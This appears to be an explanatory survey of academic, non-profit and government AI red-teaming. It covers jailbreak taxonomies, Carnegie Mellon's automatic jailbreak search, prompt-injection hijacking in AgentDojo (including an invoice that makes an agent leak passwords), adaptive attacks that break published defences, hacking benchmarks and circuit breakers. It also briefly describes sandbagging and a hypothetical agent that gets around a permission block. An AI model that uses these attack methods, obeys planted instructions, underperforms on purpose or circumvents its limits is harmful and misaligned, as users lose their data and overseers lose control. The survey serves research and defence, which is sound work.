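# Research groups working on AI security and safety at universities, non-profits and government institutes

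## What is red-teaming, and who does it outside the AI companies?

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent or in the public interest, to find its weaknesses before others do. AI companies do this to their own models before release. University laboratories, non-profits and government institutes do it too. These outside groups developed many of the publicly known attacks on AI systems and many of the methods for measuring how well a model resists them.

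The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red meant the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to probe the security of classified systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recounts this history and argues that red-teaming began as a way of questioning a plan before anyone carried it out, but that AI companies have narrowed it to hunting for flaws in models they have already built. The criticism is fair, though outside groups mostly have little choice, because they aren't included in the planning and can only test finished models.

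Professional red-teamers disagree about what the work includes. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, a participant from a firm that tests other companies' systems described the job as simulating hackers, while a risk manager compared it to moderating internet content, but in advance.

A red team changes its approach according to what the model does, whereas a benchmark scores every model in the same way on a fixed set of tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, counts this flexibility as a key advantage. It also notes that results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use, and that some researchers doubt the results are reproducible. Nearly every finding in this field has to be read with the knowledge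 that a successful attack proves a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one shows only that the team did not find any with the time and access it had.

### The vocabulary of an attack

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers fit these models with safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Safeguards include training the model itself to refuse and adding separate filters that check its inputs and outputs.

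A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's catalogue of attacks, sorts hand-made jailbreaks into two families. The first exploits competing objectives. The developer trained the model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and the attacker words the request so that these two aims conflict. The second exploits a gap in training by putting the request into a form that the model understands but that its refusal training didn't cover.

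A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. It is worse for a developer than an ordinary jailbreak because an attacker can develop it once and then use it for almost any request. An attack can also transfer, which means it works on models other than the one it was found on.

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. The software around the model prompts it, carries out the action it selects, puts the result into the next prompt and repeats. This loop gives attackers another way in, because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, and a sentence in a web page can therefore work as a command. Agent hijacking, which much of the literature calls indirect prompt injection, is hiding instructions in data that an agent reads so that it does the attacker's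 task. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a hijacking, where the attacker is a third party.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends on how success is judged, and the judge may be another model. In *Our Research Agenda*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, describes one of its tests of criminal misuse, in which a language model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The number of attempts matters even more. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A developer could therefore accurately report a 2% success rate even though an attacker who tried 100 times would probably succeed. Two published rates are hard to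 compare without knowing how many attempts each test allowed.

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular model or defence under test, rather than taken from a fixed list of known attacks. The distinction arose because, for years, researchers published defences that held against existing attacks and then fell to stronger ones. In one study cited by Vassilev and colleagues, Florian Tramèr and colleagues bypassed 13 such defences. A low success rate for old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. A better measure is the success rate that a skilled person reaches after studying the defence.

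In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before its public release. This is useful because the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing of this kind has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations.

### Can it, will it on request, will it unasked?

Red teams test a model to answer three different questions, and people often confuse the answer to one with the answer to another. In an invented example, a water company wants an AI agent to read its email, keep its maintenance schedule and write small scripts for the control room. An outside team gets the model two months before release.

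The team starts with a capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do harm at all. It builds a cyber range, a simulated computer network for rehearsing attacks, and models it on the water company's own network. It then switches off the model's safeguards, because the team can't measure the model's skill if it refuses, and instructs the agent to break in and reach the pumps. The agent succeeds in three runs out of ten.

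To test for misuse, the team now switches the safeguards back on and tries to beat them. A tester poses as a criminal and asks for the same break-in, and the model refuses. After four days, the tester finds a jailbreak that gets past the refusal and also works on most of the other harmful requests on the team's list. A colleague tests for hijacking by hiding an instruction in a supplier's invoice. The agent reads the invoice during its normal work and forwards a set of maintenance passwords to a stranger.

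The alignment test involves no attacker. The team gives the agent the routine job of clearing out old log files and tells it to leave the control system alone. A permission setting blocks part of the job. The team watches whether the agent reports the problem or works around the block by changing a control-system setting to finish. If it changes the setting, it has acted against its instructions without an adversary causing it to.

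The risk depends on all of these answers together. A jailbreak matters less if the model has no skill at breaking into networks. A highly skilled model may be tolerable if its safeguards hold, but confidence in them depends on how hard the red team tried to break them. Each answer can also be wrong for a different reason. Models often don't show everything they can do until testers draw it out with better prompts, better tools or extra training, so a capability score is best read as a lower bound. Alignment tests can miss rare behaviour. If an agent misbehaves in one run in a thousand, a test of 100 runs will miss it about nine times in ten.

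The AI Security Institute plans tests for sandbagging, where a model detects that it is being evaluated and underperforms on purpose. Such a model would get a reassuringly low capability score because of an alignment failure. The institute studies capabilities, safeguards and what it calls propensity, a model's tendency to misbehave, as separate strands, but the possibility of sandbagging means that nobody can be fully sure what a model can do without knowing whether it is aligned.

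### Security, safety and alignment

The groups that do this work call it AI security, AI safety or AI alignment. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose separating the first two by intent, with security meaning protection against deliberate attacks and safety meaning the avoidance of harm that nobody intended. They use an example from computer networks. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from a message, lets the receiver notice when noise on the line has garbled it. An attacker, however, can change the message and compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against attacks requires a secret key.

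They treat alignment as the part of safety concerned with whether an AI system's goals match what people intend. In the water company's case, the doctored invoice is a security problem, and the agent working around its permissions is an alignment problem. If the agent had misread a table and scheduled the wrong repair, that would be a safety problem involving no attacker or misaligned goal.

In practice, people use the two terms much less consistently than this. Lin and colleagues trace the broad sense of "AI safety" to discussions, from the mid-2000s onwards, about hypothetical machines of superhuman ability. Those discussions focused on protecting humanity from the machine, and less on the exact cause of the harm. The first *International AI Safety Report*, of 2025, follows this broad sense and puts malicious use under safety. Cisco (2025), which sells network and security products, includes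 ethics, fairness and transparency in its definition of safety, and notes that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define both terms inconsistently. The UK's AI Safety Institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, but its research agenda still covers misaligned models. A group's name is therefore a poor guide to what it tests, and it is safer to check which of the three questions a study put to the model.

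Jailbreaks are hard to classify under any of these schemes. They are deliberate attacks, which makes them a security matter, but they may produce the kind of dangerous advice that safety researchers try to prevent. This is one reason people from both traditions came to work on the same problem.

### From altered images to state institutes

Security researchers were studying attacks on machine learning before today's chatbots existed. By 2004, they had shown that spammers could fool the simple statistical filters of the day. In 2013, two groups, around Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found an efficient way to alter inputs so that a model misclassifies them. Szegedy's group named these inputs adversarial examples. In Szegedy's version, the attacker looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model assign it to a class of the attacker's choosing. With full access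 to the model, the attacker can calculate which way to adjust each pixel. The altered image can look unchanged to a person.

Academics then tried the idea on physical objects. One team printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition, and another put black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misread them. Researchers proposed defences, but most failed. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, for example, bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

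Work on AI safety and security moved quickly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. Also in 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Andy Zou and colleagues showed that automatically generated strings of text could act as universal jailbreaks that transfer between language models. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) recounts how President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and the practice of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic made red-teaming a standard part of AI evaluation.

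The UK taskforce changed its name in September 2023 and then became the AI Safety Institute. The UK and the US both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, the month of the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

### What each kind of body can do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the UK and US institutes, and the Japanese one that followed, as technical government bodies that focus on advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. Such an institute can test a model and tell the developer what it found, but it cannot itself block a release, so it depends on the company's cooperation. The paper cites critics who worry that the closeness this requires might affect the institutes' impartiality.

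A government institute can bring influence and access to secret information. The UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science ministry, has over 100 technical staff and says it has priority access to top models. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the national security community, which have information about real attackers that universities cannot get. The institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives, so outsiders have to take part of its work on trust.

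Non-profits such as METR, which tests what AI agents can do, lack government backing and access to classified information. They get access to models through agreements with developers, which may let them test a model before release or see more of it than a customer would. The terms largely determine what the testers can examine and what they can say afterwards.

University groups are the freest to publish but usually have the least access. They rarely get hold of unreleased models and work mainly with commercial models, through their public interfaces, and open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues note that outside teams in general have limited access but can offer distinct insights, and that red teams with little access or few resources frequently miss bugs.

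Limited access to companies' models is less of an obstacle for university labs than it might seem, because an attack developed on one model can also work on another. Researchers can use full knowledge of an open-weight model's internals to compute an attack, then try it on a company's closed model through the public interface and publish the result without anyone's permission.

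## Which attacks and tests came from university laboratories?

The best-known attack to transfer from open models to closed ones came from Carnegie Mellon University in 2023. Before then, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, and the results were fragile. Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, with colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind, wrote a program that searched for jailbreaks automatically. University laboratories later built many of the tools for testing AI agents as well.

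### Carnegie Mellon's automatic jailbreak

Researchers had tried to automate jailbreaks before, without much success. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attacks on images adjust pixels by tiny amounts, but tokens can't be adjusted that way, so those methods don't carry over directly.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found an effective way to search automatically for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Their program adds a short string to a harmful request and measures how likely the model is to start its reply by agreeing. It uses the model's parameters to estimate which changes to the string would raise that likelihood, tries a batch of them, keeps the best one and repeats. This optimisation doesn't require knowing why a string works.

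A string tuned to one request on one model may not work anywhere else. The team therefore had the program search for a single string that raised the score on 25 harmful requests and several open models at once. A string that works on all of them probably exploits something the models have in common, so it is more likely to work on a model that wasn't used in the search.

A string computed on the small chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, worked on that model for 84% of 100 new requests, compared with 35% for the best earlier automatic method. The team then tried strings computed on other open models against commercial chatbots, using 388 harmful requests. The strings worked for 86.6% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 66.0% with Google's PaLM 2, 47.9% with an early Claude model, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2. Without any attack, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests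 and GPT-4 with 8.0%.

Those rates are somewhat generous, because Zou and colleagues counted a success if any one of several strings worked, and they checked eight of PaLM 2's answers to each request. The best single short string had a success rate of 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. But when one member of the team spent up to 30 seconds rewording by hand each request that GPT-3.5 still refused, the model complied with nearly all of them.

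The strings also transferred unevenly, as Claude 2 shows. The team suspected that they worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. After a certain point, searching for longer made the strings work better on the models used for the search but worse on other developers' models.

The team told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the results before publishing. It worried more broadly about the approach of training a model on everything and then teaching it to refuse. In computer vision, a decade of work on similar attacks had produced defences that almost nobody used, because they were slow, made models worse and covered only a narrow range of attacks.

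The 2023 figures are for models that are now several generations old, and researchers have since become less impressed with this kind of search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the Carnegie Mellon paper, calls attacks computed from a model's internals "still unreliable" for text. According to the paper, the 2023 method makes about 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce one 20-token string, and skilled people routinely do better. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues now prefer automated attacks that produce ordinary sentences.

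### AgentDojo and the hijacked assistant

Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich studied agent hijacking, in which the attacker has no direct contact with the model and instead plants instructions in the data an agent works with. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this in four environments that simulate offices and accounts, where the agent does routine work. Each environment has its own tools, tasks for the agent and goals for the attacker.

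| Environment | What the agent handles | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar, cloud files | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | Team messages, web pages, files | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | Flights, hotels, restaurants, cars | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | Payments and statements | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker's task in the same environment, which gives 629 test cases in the first version. In one pair, the user wants to know how many appointments are in today's calendar, and the attacker wants the agent to email out a security code. For each user task, the designers recorded which tools an agent has to call to complete it. This lets them put the attacker's text where the agent will read it. Otherwise, an agent could pass the test by never opening the email that contains the attacker's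 text.

After each run, a short program inspects the simulated accounts. If the security code has gone to the attacker's address, the attack succeeded. Many other benchmarks use a second language model as the judge, but here an injected instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

AgentDojo reports three numbers: the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task under attack without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate. All three matter because an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure, and so is one too incompetent to follow the attacker's instructions.

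The models of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and most completed 10 to 25 percentage points fewer user tasks under attack. The more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, since weaker models often tried to follow the injected instruction but failed to carry it out.

Success rates varied widely with the details of the attack. Against GPT-4o, an injected message that addressed both the model and the user by name succeeded in 47.7% of cases. Getting the user's name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. In the Slack environment, where outsiders wrote much of what the agent read, attacks worked 92% of the time. One travel attack never worked. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker, and the agent often did only one of the two.

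The best defence in the study has the agent pick the tools it needs before it looks at any outside data, then removes its access to the rest. An agent asked only to summarise emails loses the ability to send them, so an attacker can't make it send one. The defence cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It doesn't help when the job itself requires the tools the attack needs, which was true of 17% of the test cases, or when the agent can't tell which tools it needs until it sees an earlier result. It also doesn't stop an attacker who only wants to bias the answer, for example with a hotel listing that persuades the agent to recommend that hotel.

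AgentDojo became a common basis for later work, including hijacking tests by the US government's testing centre. By June 2026 it offered over 900 pairs of user and attacker tasks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers in all four AgentDojo environments to see whether a model that looks safer than its rivals against one route of attack also does against another. If it doesn't, a single AgentDojo ranking is a poor basis for choosing a model.

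The original tasks also don't reflect that instructions from strangers are often useful in real work. For example, an agent returning a parcel may have to follow the instructions on the shop's web page. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on models that check an agent's actions, describes a newer benchmark called AgentDyn that includes such helpful instructions, along with longer jobs in shopping, software projects and daily life. A defence that makes an agent ignore every instruction in its data could do well on AgentDojo but be useless on AgentDyn.

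### Why fixed lists of attacks mislead

One defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tried, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's instructions after each piece of outside data. They judged it reasonable against their own attack but unlikely to withstand one designed to beat it. The following year, Tramèr and 13 co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested it against attacks of that kind.

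Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences and attacked each with whatever method they thought most likely to work on it. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of them, whereas the papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported rates near zero. The rate against prompt sandwiching rose from as little as 1% with AgentDojo's ready-made attacks to over 95%, and the rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist hijacking, rose from 2% to 96%.

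| Kind of defence | The idea | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions keep the model on the user's task or tell it to refuse harmful ones | Over 95% on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% on RPO |
| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | 100% on Circuit Breakers, every case tried on StruQ, 96% on MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | A separate model screens the text for attacks | Over 90% on Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% on PIGuard |
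| Secret checks | The system runs a hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Every case tried on Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% on MELON |

The automated attacks are of existing kinds, and each runs in a loop. It proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to success against the defended system, and uses the promising ones to write the next batch. In one version, a language model suggests variations on earlier attempts. In another, the attacking model itself learns from rewards. The team also ran a contest in which over 500 people tried to break the defences. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the method of varying earlier attempts succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

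The gap between 1% and 95% comes from who chooses the examples. A list of known attacks contains some of what worked on older systems, and the designers of a defence have usually seen that list or trained on something like it. In most of machine learning, a model that handles familiar cases well and strange cases badly is still fairly useful, but in security the attacker can study the defence and then choose the strange cases. Even people who specialise in attacks can overrate their own defences. Andy Zou, for example, was on the team that developed Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that were broken.

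This is a worst-case test, so its results are easy to overinterpret. Nasr and colleagues used plenty of computing power and didn't measure how hard each defence was to break. Their program for attacking filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a criminal might not be able to see. A defence that lengthens an attack from a minute to a week could still be worth having, and they recommend filters for stopping unsophisticated attackers. They also warn against ranking the 12 defences by their scores, since the tests differed.

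Keeping a defense's design secret gave little protection, however. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task, and raises an alarm if the same suspicious actions appear in both runs. An attack designed without knowledge of this method still succeeded 76% of the time, because some of its texts happened to work only in the real run. An attack designed with full knowledge of the method succeeded 95% of the time.

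Nasr and colleagues suggest that designers try to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for strangers to try too. They also found that the models researchers use to grade attacks can be manipulated, so they checked every successful attack manually.

### Benchmarks of hacking

University groups have also built tests of how well AI agents can hack. An agent gets vulnerable software in an isolated environment, and a program checks whether the agent exploited the flaw.

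Early tests used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which competitors break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. Stanford's Cybench has 40 of these from professional competitions, the hardest of which took teams of human experts nearly 25 hours. The best initial result without hints was 17.5%, by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had "reportedly" scored 100% on the first attempt, according to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026).

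*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Illinois, tests whether AI agents can exploit 40 real flaws in web applications, all rated critical in the US government's public database. An agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight goals, such as knocking the site offline, stealing files, changing the database or logging in as the administrator. In the harder "zero-day" setting, the agent gets no information about the flaw. In the "one-day" setting, it gets the published description, as a criminal would after the flaw became public. The researchers took between 5 and 24 hours to set up and exploit each flaw, which helps to explain why there are only 40.

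The best agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws when given a description and five attempts. Earlier tests had suggested that AI could handle 60% of real vulnerabilities, which the project's lead researcher, Kang (2025), blamed on an unrepresentative selection of cases in his presentation *CVE-Bench*. He was right about the selection, but in February 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

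According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), OpenAI's 90% comes from running 34 of the 40 tasks in the benchmark's original version. A later audit had found problems with how that version judged success, and the Illinois team had fixed them in version 2.0 and changed one of the goals again in version 2.1. The jump from 13% to 90% is too large for grading errors alone to explain, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

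Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), working with Dawn Song, built Berkeley's *CyberGym* from crash records kept by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with random inputs. This gave them 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects without having to build cases by hand. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the program's code from before the repair, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The input must crash the old version but not the repaired one, which shows that the agent triggered this flaw and not another. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

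Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the tasks in CyberGym. GPT-5 solved 22.0%, the best result, when it could reason at length before answering, but only 7.7% otherwise. The study also found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities, some by chance as the agents worked on the tasks and others in a separate search of 431 projects. The team disclosed them to the projects' maintainers. CyberGym mainly covers errors in how C and C++ programs handle memory. These errors are common and dangerous, but a high score is weak evidence that a model can carry out other kinds of attack, such as stealing a password.

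Scores have since risen close to the maximum. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* lists OpenAI's figures of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. In August 2026 the security company TrendAI (2026) claimed 97% for a system that combines seven models from four providers. TrendAI credits the software around the models more than the models themselves, and says that about 30% of the system's solutions involved no call to a language model. The 97% therefore measures a whole product, so comparing it with a single model's score makes little sense. Another security company, depthfirst, argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real skill.

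*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a general problem by July 2026. When every leading model scores above 80%, a benchmark can hide large differences between them. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, two points behind Mythos 5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that sceptics used similar scores like these to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, since GPT-5.5 had been released without causing a catastrophe.

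A harder test, ExploitBench, produced different results. Carnegie Mellon researchers and the security company Bugcrowd built it from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It scores how far an agent gets, from triggering a flaw to running any command on the target machine. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints, reached the final stage on 21 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. Without hints, Mythos Preview's average score barely dropped. One of the benchmark's creators read Mythos Preview's transcripts and compared the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher.

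Money may explain some of the gap. The full Mythos run cost about $36,428, against $3,075 for GPT-5.5 run through OpenAI's Codex agent. Wang and colleagues spent a little over $40,000 in model fees, plus 1,000 hours on high-end chips, on CyberGym's entire evaluation of 11 models. Costs like these lead university groups to seek help from the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the ExploitBench team free credits. Anthropic also ran the Claude models itself and sent the transcripts to the team, who verified them.

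David Brumley of Bugcrowd, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), cautioned that the result concerns one very complicated program and might not carry over to an ordinary web application. The flaws were also public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them, although some of the flaws had no published exploit.

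Several groups now test whether AI agents can repair security flaws as well as exploit them. Stanford's *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. OpenAI's Codex agent patched 90% of them but exploited only 32.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. The agents that the researchers built themselves had more similar scores on the two tasks. AI would have favoured defenders if patching had stayed as far ahead as it was for Codex and Claude Code, but exploit scores on other benchmarks have risen a great deal since.

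Berkeley's newer tests go beyond reproducing a known crash. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers the whole process from discovering a flaw to patching it. ExploitGym, which Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes as a Berkeley-led collaboration, tests whether an agent can turn a flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored only 39.5% on it, according to OpenAI. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) presents both tests as part of a new Frontier AI Cybersecurity Observatory, which is meant to publish measurements continuously. That is probably more useful than another one-off paper, because models quickly reached high scores on the earlier benchmarks.

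### University alignment groups

Some of the best-known university groups in AI safety do little red-teaming. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded in 2016, mostly studies how to design machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to ask and accept correction. But Russell was also a co-author of *Tensor Trust* (2023), by Sam Toyer and colleagues, which collected prompt injections from players of an online game. Nasr and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that people are still better than machines at finding attacks.

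Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group. As a student, he worked with Russell on the theory of uncertain machines. Stephen Casper, a member of the group, and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outsiders cannot examine a model properly if they can only send it questions and read its answers. For example, auditors who had the parameters of a company's model could run a search like the one in the Carnegie Mellon attack on it directly, instead of hoping that a string computed on another model would transfer.

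Mila, the Quebec institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, studies machine learning broadly, and safety is one of its many topics. Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. He and other Mila researchers contributed to *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning* (2024), by Seanie Lee and colleagues. An attacking model that is rewarded for every success tends to find one trick and repeat it. The paper presents a way to train the attacker to produce many different attacks, so that developers can use them to protect a model against more than one trick.

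## What has the Center for AI Safety contributed?

Andy Zou, who helped develop Carnegie Mellon's automatic jailbreak, has also worked with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco. The public knows CAIS mainly for its 2023 statement on extinction risk, which CAIS says 600 researchers and public figures signed. It is better known among researchers for benchmarks that measure how well models resist attack and how much dangerous knowledge they have.

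Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in 2022. Hendrycks, who has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley, is its executive director. He also advises Elon Musk's company xAI for a symbolic $1 salary and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). TIME's 2023 profile, *Dan Hendrycks*, put the CAIS staff at "more than a dozen". CAIS has since expanded. Its *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced both Kim's appointment and the Frontier Security Institute, a new body in Washington that will work with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress.

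CAIS also runs a computing cluster for outside researchers. The cluster supports about 20 research labs and 100 researchers, according to the CAIS *About us* page.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has an unusual rule, set out on its *AI Safety Research* page, against pursuing research that makes models safer by making them more capable in general. A more capable model often makes fewer mistakes, but companies already have commercial reasons to build one. CAIS still measures capabilities. In January 2025 it released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and later that year the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much remote work AI can automate. Neither project trains a model, though developers tend to aim for high scores on popular tests.

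### HarmBench

By early 2024, researchers had published many automatic jailbreaks, but nobody could say which worked best. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that earlier papers had evaluated them in at least nine different ways and rarely compared the same attacks. The attack success rate could also change by up to 30% depending on how much text researchers let the model produce before checking its answer. HarmBench therefore fixes the output length at 512 tokens and tests every attack on the same requests with the same judge.

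HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, which are things an attacker tries to make a model do. To choose them, the team summarised the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms. Of the 510 requests, 200 are self-contained, 100 are for copyrighted text, 110 come with an image and 100 with background information. In one request with background information, the model gets a voter's profile and has to write her a personalised email containing election disinformation.

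The background makes the requests more realistic and the answers harder to find elsewhere. One of the researchers took 20 requests from HarmBench's background set and 20 from each of two older collections, and spent ten minutes searching Google for an answer to each. The searches turned up answers to 50% and 55% of the older requests but to none of those from HarmBench. The team also removed requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as to write encryption software, because a developer wouldn't want its model to refuse them.

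The study ran 18 attack methods on 33 models, 24 of them open and nine closed. The methods included the Carnegie Mellon search, attacks in which one language model rewrites requests to fool another, jailbreaks written by people, and making the request directly. Several of the open model families came in different sizes, which let the team check whether size affected how well a model resisted attacks.

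An answer counts as harmful if the model clearly tried to do what the attacker wanted, even if it did it badly. Malicious code that doesn't run still counts. This separates a model's willingness from its skill. The team trained a version of Llama 2 to judge the answers. They tested it on awkward cases, such as answers that open with a refusal and then comply, and found that many earlier judges got these wrong. For copyrighted text, a program checks whether the answer contains the protected passage.

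Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked well on all of them. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and resistance within six model families, at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, although earlier research had suggested that larger models were harder to break. The exception was copyrighted text, which attacks extracted more often from the largest models, perhaps because smaller ones couldn't reproduce it. Resistance varied much more between families, so the way a developer trains a model probably matters more than its size.

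The team also developed a defence called R2D2, which repeatedly runs the Carnegie Mellon attack against a model during training and teaches the model to refuse the resulting prompts. The attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against a model trained this way, compared with 31.8% against the small Llama 2 chat model. R2D2 helped less against other kinds of attack.

These scores are out of date because developers have since replaced the models several times, but the benchmark is still in use. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it as a standardised framework that is especially valuable for developing attacks and defences together. The benchmark has two weaknesses. Its requests have been public since 2024, so developers can train on them. It also counts a model's failed attempt to carry out a harmful request as a successful attack,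 so a high attack success rate doesn't show that anyone would get useful help. AgentHarm, a later benchmark that CAIS researchers worked on, addresses the second weakness by testing whether a jailbroken agent can still complete a malicious task with several steps.

### Circuit breakers

R2D2 protects a model mainly against the attack used in training. Researchers at CAIS and Carnegie Mellon hoped to avoid this problem by changing what happens inside the model when it starts to produce harmful output.

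They built on representation engineering, which they had introduced in 2023. Each layer of a model turns the text it processes into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Researchers can compare the representations of different texts to find a direction that corresponds to a concept such as refusal. Adding to the representation in that direction makes the model refuse more often, and subtracting makes it refuse less often. An attacker with access to the parameters can do this too.

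Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used the idea as a defence in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Several of them worked at Gray Swan, a company that tests and protects AI models. The team reasoned that people can ask for something harmful in endless ways, but the model's internal state while it writes the answer should be similar each time. If training disrupts that state, the defence shouldn't need to recognise the attack.

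The method starts with two copies of a model and trains only one of them. It uses a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary ones, and it minimises

L = a · max(0, cos(r, r′)) + b · ‖r − r′‖

where r is the representation in the original copy and r′ the representation in the copy under training. The first term applies to harmful texts. It is zero once r and r′ are at right angles, which means that the new model's internal state no longer resembles the one that produced the harmful answer. The second term applies to ordinary texts and keeps the two copies as close as possible. As training proceeds, a falls and b rises. When a jailbreak gets past the finished model's refusal, the answer should break down into incoherent text or turn into a refusal.

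The results looked very good. The researchers tested a small Mistral model on HarmBench requests and compared circuit breakers with R2D2.

| Attack on Mistral 7B | Ordinary model | With R2D2 | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon search | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
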